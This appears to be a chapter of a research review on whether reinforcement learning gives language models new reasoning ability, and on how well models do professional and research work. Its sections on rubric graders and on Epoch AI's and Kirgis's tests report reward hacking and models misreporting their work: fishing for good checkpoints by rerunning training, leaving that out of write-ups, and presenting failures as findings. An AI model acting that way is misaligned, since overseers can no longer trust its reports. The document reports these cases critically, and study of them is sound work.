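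## Training experiments: new ability, or better use of old ability?

Besides testing finished models with altered questions, researchers can train a model themselves and compare it with the version they started from. This removes many of the differences that complicate a comparison between o1 and GPT-4o. In most of these experiments, reasoning training makes right answers more likely. Their results conflict on whether it enables a model to solve problems it could not solve before, and nearly all of them use models much smaller than the leading ones.

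### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek published its recipe in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The simplest version produced R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1. DeepSeek started from V3's base model, which had been through pretraining only, and gave it no examples of reasoning to imitate. For each question, training went through four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers.
2. A program rewards each answer for a correct result and for following the required format.
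3. The software compares each answer's reward with the group's average.
4. It adjusts the model's weights to make the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

This algorithm is called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. An answer with reward r gets the relative reward

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

Suppose four answers get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1 for correctness. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives relative rewards of +1, −1, −1 and +1. A rare success counts for more, so if only one answer in 16 is right, it gets +3.9 and each wrong answer gets −0.26. GRPO also limits how much the model can change in one update.

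DeepSeek trained the model on 32 questions per step for 10,400 steps. The model wrote about 16 answers to each question, or about 5.3 million in total. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% with one answer per question, and taking a vote among several answers raised it to 86.7%. The model also began to write longer answers and recheck its work, although DeepSeek did not directly reward either behavior.

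The 62-point rise probably overstates the gain in mathematical ability, because a base model often fails to answer in the expected form. After ordinary training, V3 scored 39% on the same exam, and R1-Zero scored 39 points higher than that.

### Counting a problem as solved

To find out whether training adds new ability, researchers give the base model many attempts at each problem. They use pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. If a model writes n answers to a problem and c of them are correct, the estimate for that problem is

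pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With ten answers, two of them correct, there are 252 ways to choose five. In 56 of these, both correct answers are left out, so pass@5 is 1 − 56/252 = 0.78. The same model's pass@1 on this problem is only 0.2.

A large k can reveal solutions that a model rarely finds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Training that raises its success rate to 60% would add 59 points to pass@1 but only about eight to pass@256.

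### Base models catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models of up to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the earlier versions caught up and usually overtook them within tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and physics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points with 128 attempts.

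On the 2024 AIME, a base model solved nearly all the problems that its version trained with reinforcement learning solved. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning makes existing solutions more likely without adding new ones. A distilled model, which is trained to imitate a stronger model's answers, did better than the base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested.

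Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the same pattern in a model with four billion parameters, then examined which of its token choices training had changed. They ran the base and trained models side by side. They used the trained model's token at the roughly 4% of positions where the two models' top choices differed, and the base model's token everywhere else. The table below shows the results, in percent, on 120 AIME problems.

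| Model | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.3 | 31.0 | 61.6 |
| Trained | 19.8 | 39.4 | 61.4 |
| Base with the trained model's choices | 19.0 | 41.7 | 67.5 |

The borrowed tokens recovered about nine tenths of the gain in pass@1. Making the base model begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered about a third of the gain. But inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule cut accuracy by more than half. Training apparently taught the model when to change its approach, not just to write certain words.

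The combination also solved more problems at k = 256 than the trained model alone. A low pass@256 after training may therefore be partly due to less varied answers. The combination's lead over the base model is less certain, because its 95% confidence interval includes zero.

### Lucky guesses

Pass@k gives full credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning, and this matters more as k grows. Each AIME problem has only 1,000 possible answers, so random guessing would solve about 23% of the problems at k = 256 and 64% at k = 1,024.

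*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore counts an answer only if its reasoning is also correct. It compares a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a version trained on mathematics. The base model caught up on the usual measure, but the trained model stayed ahead on the stricter one at every k up to 1,024 on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Training helped less on easier tests, and it did not improve results on Minerva.

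Another language model, with eight billion parameters, judged the reasoning. The researchers ran it several times on each answer and checked some of its judgments by hand, but the judgments could still be biased towards the style of a trained model.

Yue and colleagues also checked the base model's reasoning by hand. It produced at least one valid chain of reasoning for 24 of the 25 hardest GSM8K problems it solved, and for five of six of the hardest AIME problems, excluding one unclear case. These samples are small, but base models also caught up in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck. Guessing explains some of the pattern in mathematics, but probably not all of it.

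### Longer training and harder problems

Another objection, from Nvidia's ProRL paper, is that earlier studies stopped training before the model could explore. The researchers trained a small model for much longer and on more kinds of problem, and reported that it solved problems its starting model could not.

In *The Invisible Leash?*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), some of whom had worked on ProRL, tested ProRL's released models with up to thousands of attempts per question. The second version solved 48 questions that the starting model never solved, most of them outside mathematics, but failed on 175 that the starting model solved. On a hard graph-colouring task, the first version's accuracy with one attempt was 96%, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts.

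Longer training extended what the model could solve, but the model lost more than it gained. The starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so this was not a test of reasoning training from scratch. The AIME results are particularly weak evidence because random guessing would score almost 100% with 8,192 attempts per problem. With that many attempts on the 2024 exam, the starting model scored 93.3% and the first ProRL model scored 83.3%.

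GRPO can stall on hard problems because when every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question. A model that succeeds once in 200 tries will get at least one right answer in only 8% of groups of 16, but in 92% of groups of 512. *BroRL* (2025) used 512 answers per question to train a ProRL model that had stopped improving after 3,000 steps. The model began improving again, and it surpassed the results of continued training with 16 answers in about 35 fewer hours.

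In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a few of a teacher's worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then continued with reinforcement learning. Across five models with seven or eight billion parameters, pass@256 (the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts) rose by an average of 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The new ability may have come from the teacher, but the result shows that training can take a model beyond its initial ability.

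Two 2026 studies report larger extensions without such help. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the base model solved none of the problems in the two hardest groups, even with 1,024 attempts. After reinforcement learning, it reliably solved such problems within 16. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) tested models that use tools over several rounds. On the hardest kind of task, the trained model was less reliable than the base model with one attempt, but it overtook the base model at about four attempts and its lead kept growing up to 64, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. On ordinary mathematics problems, the agent study found no consistent difference.

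The effect of reinforcement learning also depends on the model's earlier training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning on a partly pretrained model raised both pass@1 and pass@32 on school mathematics. When the researchers first trained the model on worked examples, reinforcement learning mainly made its existing solutions more likely.

### When is an ability new?

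A language model gives every text a nonzero probability, so strictly speaking, training never makes an impossible answer possible. In practice, an answer counts as possible only if the model can produce it in a realistic number of attempts.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that training can build new skills by improving the simpler ones they depend on. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right 30% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about six times in a million. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model will solve it 35% of the time. Training would then have made the problem solvable in practice by improving steps the model could already do some of the time.

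The dispute is therefore partly about where to draw the line between new ability and better use of old ability. Yue and colleagues' result is good evidence that the training they studied mostly improved reliability on problems the model could already solve within a few hundred attempts. It doesn't show that reinforcement learning can never extend what a model can do. The improved reliability is valuable either way to someone who needs one dependable answer.

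### Random rewards

Training can raise a model's accuracy even when the rewards are random and so don't depend on whether its answers are correct. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that random rewards raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for rewarding correct answers. Random rewards often brought no gain for models from the Llama and OLMo families.

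The Qwen model often wrote its reasoning as computer code without running it, and it tended to do better when it did so. The share of such answers rose from 65% to over 90% during training with uninformative rewards. Shao and colleagues attribute this to GRPO's limit on the size of each change to the model, which can strengthen existing tendencies even when the rewards are uninformative.

*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes two other explanations. One is contamination. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the Qwen model reconstructed the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for a Llama model. The gains from random rewards also largely vanished on the newer 2025 AIME. The other is that stronger models benefit more, which is suggested by improvements in some models outside the Qwen family. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the prompt matters.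 When the questions were strings of random tokens, results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem.

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu also dispute the starting score. They argue that several such studies, including this one, tested their base models in ways that understated the models' ability. According to Graphcore's *Spurious Rewards*, a summary of the work, the Qwen model's correct starting score may be 64.3% instead of 49.4%. If the scores after training stay the same, the gain from random rewards shrinks to 6.5 points and the gain from correct rewards to 14.2. Random rewards would then produce less than half the gain that correct rewards do, instead of nearly three quarters.

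These results make a gain on an old test with one family of models weak evidence that a training method works, though they don't show that correct rewards are unnecessary. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing several families and including a run with random rewards for comparison.

### From mathematics to other subjects

Training on mathematics would be more useful if it also improved a model's performance on other tasks. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics alone. One learned to imitate a larger model's correct solutions, and the other was trained with reinforcement learning on the same questions. Each score in this table is an average of four tests, in percent.

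| Model | Mathematics | Other reasoning | Other language tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| Imitated long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

The paper reports an average of 60.0 for reinforcement learning on other reasoning tasks, but the four scores it lists average 51.0. One of the four is for GPQA Diamond, where the score rose from 42.6% to 57.7%. The other language tasks include following instructions and answering questions in a conversation.

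About two thirds of the gain in other reasoning came from a single planning test, on which the base model scored 10.7% and the reinforcement learning version 65.4%. The imitating version improved even more on that test, so both versions may mainly have learned to answer in the expected format. Without that test, the average gain from reinforcement learning falls from 21 points to 9.5, which is still considerable for a model trained only on mathematics.

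Huan and colleagues also tested more than 20 existing models and found that gains carried over to other areas more consistently in those trained with reinforcement learning. This is probably because reinforcement learning trains a model on its own answers, and so changes it less. In their experiment, it mostly changed the model's use of words that structure an argument, such as "but" and "so", while imitation affected many unrelated words.

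Imitation may still be better at introducing new solutions. Wu and colleagues trained another Qwen model both ways on one set of mathematics problems. With one attempt at each Minerva problem, the model solved 40.8% after reinforcement learning and 36.0% after imitation. With 256 attempts, it solved 55.1% after reinforcement learning and 66.9% after imitation.

### Reasoning examples or a larger model?

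Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues (2025), in *Scale or Reason?*, studied imitation more closely. A large Qwen model answered the same questions with its thinking mode on and off. Smaller models then learned from either the long reasoning or the ordinary answers, so only the form of the examples differed. This table shows the smaller models' percentage scores on general tasks after training only on mathematics.

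| Parameters (billions) | No options given: ordinary examples | No options given: reasoning examples | Multiple choice: ordinary examples | Multiple choice: reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 31.8 | 8.2 | 45.7 | 30.8 |
| 1.5 | 50.8 | 38.3 | 62.9 | 54.8 |
| 3 | 59.8 | 48.6 | 70.0 | 69.5 |
| 7 | 66.5 | 60.4 | 76.5 | 83.2 |
| 14 | 70.8 | 69.2 | 81.5 | 90.3 |

Small models trained on mathematical reasoning did much worse on general tasks than small models trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. On multiple-choice tasks, the models trained on reasoning did better from seven billion parameters up. On tasks without answer choices, they had almost caught up at 14 billion. When the training examples covered many subjects, reasoning helped models of every size on general tasks without answer choices. The harm therefore seems to come from training a model that is too small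 on long reasoning about a narrow subject.

Training on reasoning examples took more compute than training a model of the same size on ordinary examples, because the reasoning examples were 5 to 20 times as long. With equal training compute, a larger model trained on ordinary examples usually did at least as well as a smaller one trained on reasoning examples. On general multiple-choice tasks, for example, a seven-billion-parameter model trained on ordinary examples matched a three-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning examples with a fifth of the training compute. Reasoning was most competitive in larger models on tasks without answer options. Many of those tasks have short answers that are easy to check, so the result is weak evidence about essays or advice.

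Models often got most of the benefit of long reasoning when only a quarter to a half of their training examples contained it, and this took much less compute.

### Rewards for answers that are hard to check

A medical explanation can't be checked against an answer key the way a math answer can. DeepSeek used other models to reward R1's helpfulness, but only in the last 400 steps of its final training stage. Longer use could lead to reward hacking, in which the model raises its reward without giving better answers.

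Many researchers now use rubrics, which split the judgement into smaller criteria, and a judging model checks whether an answer meets each one. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes a study in which a mixture of rubrics and automatically checked answers worked better than either alone. In another study, training with expert-written criteria improved results on unfamiliar agent tasks for models from four billion to 235 billion parameters. This is one of the few such results on a large model.

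In *ConRub-Med*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2026) had three language models propose criteria for grading answers to medical questions, and kept only the criteria that all three supported. Their model, trained with 5,166 prompts, scored 39.0 on the difficult part of HealthBench, a test of health advice. An earlier method scored 37.3 with 28,000 prompts. HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so some of the improvement may come from learning what such graders reward.

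*MetaRubric* (2026) found that judges using rubrics sometimes gave high marks for information that was missing from the answer. Training on such marks teaches a model to satisfy the judge, and a test with a similar judge might not reveal the problem.

### What rests on small models

The claim that base models catch up after many attempts comes from tests of open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The evidence on random rewards, the transfer experiment and the comparison of training costs all come from models with 14 billion or fewer. Wen and colleagues explain that most researchers can't afford to run reinforcement learning on anything larger. R1-Zero is much bigger, but DeepSeek reported its accuracy for single answers and for a vote among several answers. Those results don't show whether its base model could have solved the same problems with hundreds of attempts.

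Some of these findings change with model size. In Wu and colleagues' data, models lost 6% to 7% of solvable questions in training at 1.5 billion parameters, 2% to 3% at seven billion and about 1% at 14 billion. The models were also trained differently, and the larger ones could already solve most of the questions, so size may not be the only cause. One of the two 14-billion-parameter models lost 23 questions and gained 16, which could easily be due to chance.

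The proofs that AI systems found in 2026 came from much larger models, but there are no results for those models before reasoning training, so the proofs don't settle whether the training added new ability or made better use of old ability.

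## Open-ended and professional work

A lawyer's memo or a nurse's care plan has no answer key. Reasoning models produce better professional work than GPT-4o did. In one large test, experts now rate the best model's work at least as good as a professional's about three times in four. But models still fail many tasks in which one missed detail spoils the result, and in 2026 they could not carry an original research project through to a good paper. The share of the improvement that comes from longer reasoning is also harder to determine than on exams.

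### Grading without an answer key

Testers can show professionals a model's work next to a person's, without saying which is which, and ask which they prefer. Their preferences reflect qualities that are hard to list, such as whether a report suits its reader, but also favor work that looks good. OpenAI's 2024 preference test used a similar method.

Testers can also grade the work against a rubric, as researchers do when training models to reason. A rubric makes grading more consistent, but the score is only as good as the criteria, which was a main objection to the physician study.

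Testers can assess a model on research by giving it a question whose answer people have found but not yet published, then checking how close the model's answer is to theirs. This sets a realistic standard, but it may give too little credit to a model that finds a different good answer.

### GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's test of professional work, contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. In one task, a concierge at a golf club in Hawaii has to write an illustrated guide to booking the club's guest accommodation.

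The main results come from a public subset of 220 tasks, which took professionals an average of 6.7 hours each. Other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's, and each comparison took over an hour. Each model answered every task three times and three experts graded each answer, which made nearly 2,000 comparisons per model.

Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of the time. That is close to parity, but the score slightly overstates how close, because it counts ties in the model's favour. A model that wins 40% of comparisons, ties 10% and loses 50% would score 50%, even though experts preferred the human work more often. A conference poster, also titled *GDPval*, reports later results in which the top model reached about 74%, meaning experts preferred the professional's work in only about a quarter of comparisons.

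These scores measure more than correctness. Claude did especially well on layout and appearance, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy and following instructions. Two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. The comparison was not perfectly blind, since Grok sometimes named itself in its answers.

The quality of GPT-5's work also varied widely among the tasks it lost. When other experts reviewed these tasks, they thought the model's work was better than the professional's in 23% of cases. They rated about 29% as bad or catastrophic, including roughly 3% that would have been catastrophic in real use, such as a wrong diagnosis. Most of the rest was usable but weaker than the professional's.

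GDPval's prompts specify the whole task, which a manager's request often doesn't. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find the data, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. The test also excludes work that depends on conversations with colleagues or on knowledge that nobody has written down.

### More effort or a newer model?

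Patwardhan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and both models produced better work at higher effort. Since the weights stayed the same, this is good evidence that extra inference compute helps with at least some open-ended work. It may not help with all of it, since Epoch AI found almost no gain from reasoning on a test of short fiction.

For each model, this table shows how often experts strictly preferred its work and an estimate of how much faster a professional would finish a task by using it.

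| Model | Outright wins (%) | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up with one try, a review and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5 | 327× | 0.87× |
| o4-mini | 29.1 | 186× | 1.02× |
| o3 | 35.2 | 161× | 1.08× |
| GPT-5 | 39.0 | 90× | 1.12× |

o3 won almost three times as often as GPT-4o, so the gains on exams did come with gains in professional work. But o3 was also newer, and OpenAI's models could search the web and run code during the test. A model that handles those tools well will make a better spreadsheet, however long it reasons.

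Adding a prompt to check its work carefully, for example by turning its documents into images and looking at them, raised GPT-5's win rate by five points. This gain was larger than the 3.8-point gap between o3 and GPT-5.

A newer model may score higher in less time. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of everyday computer use, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. These results come from different models, so they don't show how working longer affects either model's score.

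### What checking costs

The last column of the table is much less impressive than the one before it because somebody has to check the work. Patwardhan and colleagues assumed that a professional asks the model once, reviews the result, and does the whole task by hand if the result isn't good enough. The expected time is

M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the model's time, R the review time, w the model's win rate and H the time the task takes by hand. On average, H was 404 minutes and R was 109. GPT-5 took about 4.5 minutes, so the total is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. The professional saves only 44 minutes.

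Reviewing a model's work takes 27% as long as doing the task, so a model that wins less than 27% of the time wastes the professional's time. GPT-4o's win rate was well below 27%, and o4-mini's was just above it. At GPT-5's speed, a model whose work was good enough 74% of the time would make the professional about 1.8 times as fast.

The estimate is probably too pessimistic about weak work, which a professional can often repair without starting again. It also leaves out the harm from serious mistakes that the reviewer misses, which makes it too optimistic about those cases.

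### 94.6% on GPQA, 30.7% on GDP.pdf

Surge AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, contrasts GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 94.6% on GPQA Diamond with its 30.7% on GDP.pdf, Surge AI's own test. The 30.7% was still the highest score among the 17 models that Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested in *GDP.pdf*, the paper that describes the test.

GDP.pdf has 100 questions about real documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans. Professionals in ten fields wrote the questions and a list of yes-or-no criteria for each answer. A model gets the original file and no tools, and it passes a question only if its answer meets every criterion.

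That rule explains part of the gap. If an answer has ten criteria and a model meets each one 90% of the time, independently of the others, it passes only 35% of the time. A similar rule for GPQA would group the questions in tens and fail a group for a single error, which would cut a score of 94.6% to about 57%. The effect on GDP.pdf may be smaller, because one misreading can make a model fail several criteria at once. Garre and colleagues also define a score with partial credit, but they rank the models by the strict one.

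The scores are lower still because Garre and colleagues kept a question only if at least two leading models made a serious mistake on it. GPT-5.6 Sol came out after the test and wasn't used to select questions, but it probably shares some of those models' weaknesses. Garre and colleagues warn that their pass rates describe "adversarially selected professional tasks" and not professional document work in general. The paper has no score for human professionals, who might miss some of the same footnotes.

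Some failures were clearly visual. Models miscounted windows on a floor plan and misread curves on a chart with logarithmic scales. In an example from Surge AI, a claims handler has to decide whether a storm damaged a roof. Models placed the house inside the hail zone when the map showed it outside, and they overlooked bird droppings in the photos. GPQA has no images, so it doesn't test these skills. But trouble reading images doesn't fully explain the failures, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored 84.6% with tools on MMMU Pro, a test of questions with images.

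Other failures had little to do with vision. One question asked whether an insurance policy covered a collision with a motorhome that its owner lived in. The models read the main agreement correctly and said yes, without looking for the exclusion for vehicles used as a residence. Another asked which drill features to use on a titanium pipe. Every model recommended a generally reasonable type of bit that the attached document advised against.

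Nobody can divide the 64-point gap neatly among these causes. Garre and colleagues found that most failures mixed perception errors with gaps in professional knowledge. Giving the models an accurate text version of each document would show how much of the gap depends on vision. The two scores show that a model with a high GPQA score may still read contracts poorly, but not that it is three times as good at science as at paperwork.

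More reasoning doesn't obviously help on open-ended professional work. On Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* page, Gemini 4 Neon scores 33.4% at high effort and 32.8% at medium, a difference of less than one question. Both settings use reasoning, so this doesn't rule out a benefit over no reasoning. Newer models have improved only a little. On Surge AI's *GDP.pdf* leaderboard, GPT-6 Astra scores 34.2% and GPT-6.1 Sol scores 35%. GPT-6 Astra beats GPT-5.6 Sol by 3.5 points on GDP.pdf, compared with 42 points on Terminal-Bench-Science, where automatic tests check the work.

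### Epoch AI's own work

In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the standards that an employee would have to meet. Even so, Epoch would have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

The models were better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

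The failure on every task is partly a result of how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had removed a simple chart-making task because Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try, and staff now partly automate that step. A November update, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), found that none of six models met the employee standard.

### Two tests of original research

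*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), published by Epoch AI in October, tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently found. In the human method, a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither of the tested models had seen the paper on it. Each received 3,000 hours of GPU time and a strong existing method to beat, but had no internet access.

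GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain, but its version made training much slower. Correcting for the slowdown reduced the figure to 15%. The idea also seems to have come from older methods that the model already had. According to Owen's longer report of the same name, Claude Fable 5 reached 2%, which is effectively no improvement.

Both models made their results look better by repeating almost identical training runs. If a useless method's score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above average by luck alone. Claude Fable 5 described its reruns in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but barely mentioned them in its write-up. GPT-5.6 Sol left its reruns out of its write-up. A person would therefore have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of delegating the research.

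GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 couldn't match the human paper's result even though the paper was probably in their training data, so a lack of ideas was not the only problem. But this is one task, and a model that fails to rediscover one method might do better on another.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested judgement more directly. They gave an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished AI papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing for experiments, and web access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

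The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers rejected both papers, scoring them two and one out of six. The agents had tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings. They gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours.

A shortage of inference compute can't explain this, because both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent. Over dozens of rounds, AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the authors later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in different software, nearly all the same failures appeared.

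The authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. They had also spent months on questions that the agents had six days to answer. Still, bias alone is unlikely to explain scores this low. The study's bigger weaknesses are its sample and the age of its models, which stronger ones have since replaced.

### Why software is different

Models have made much faster progress on long software tasks. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) lists METR's time horizons, which are the lengths of task that models complete half the time. The figure was about 40 minutes for o1 in 2024, six hours for GPT-5.2 in 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026. Models can now often finish tasks that would take a skilled programmer more than a day, far longer than an exam question takes. All three models can reason at length, so much of the 18-fold increase since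 o1 must come from other improvements.

Kirgis and colleagues list similar successes within AI research. For example, agents have beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where a single number shows whether a change worked. Agents fail at other tasks in the same field, and ease of checking is one of the main differences between the tasks they do well and the tasks they fail.

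A program either runs or produces an error, and tests can check its output in seconds. The model can read the error, change the code and try again without waiting for a person. Developers can also use the same tests as rewards in reasoning training. A legal memo can't be checked this way, and a professional may need an hour or two to find that it is wrong.

By GDPval's figures, a professional who keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts, reviewing each until one is good enough, works only 1.39 times as fast as by hand. If an automatic test replaced the review and GPT-5 succeeded just as often, the work would go 35 times as fast, assuming that each new attempt is independent and that the test never passes bad work. Real tests are less reliable because they check only what their writers thought of. Code that passes them may still be hard to maintain or do something the customer didn't want.
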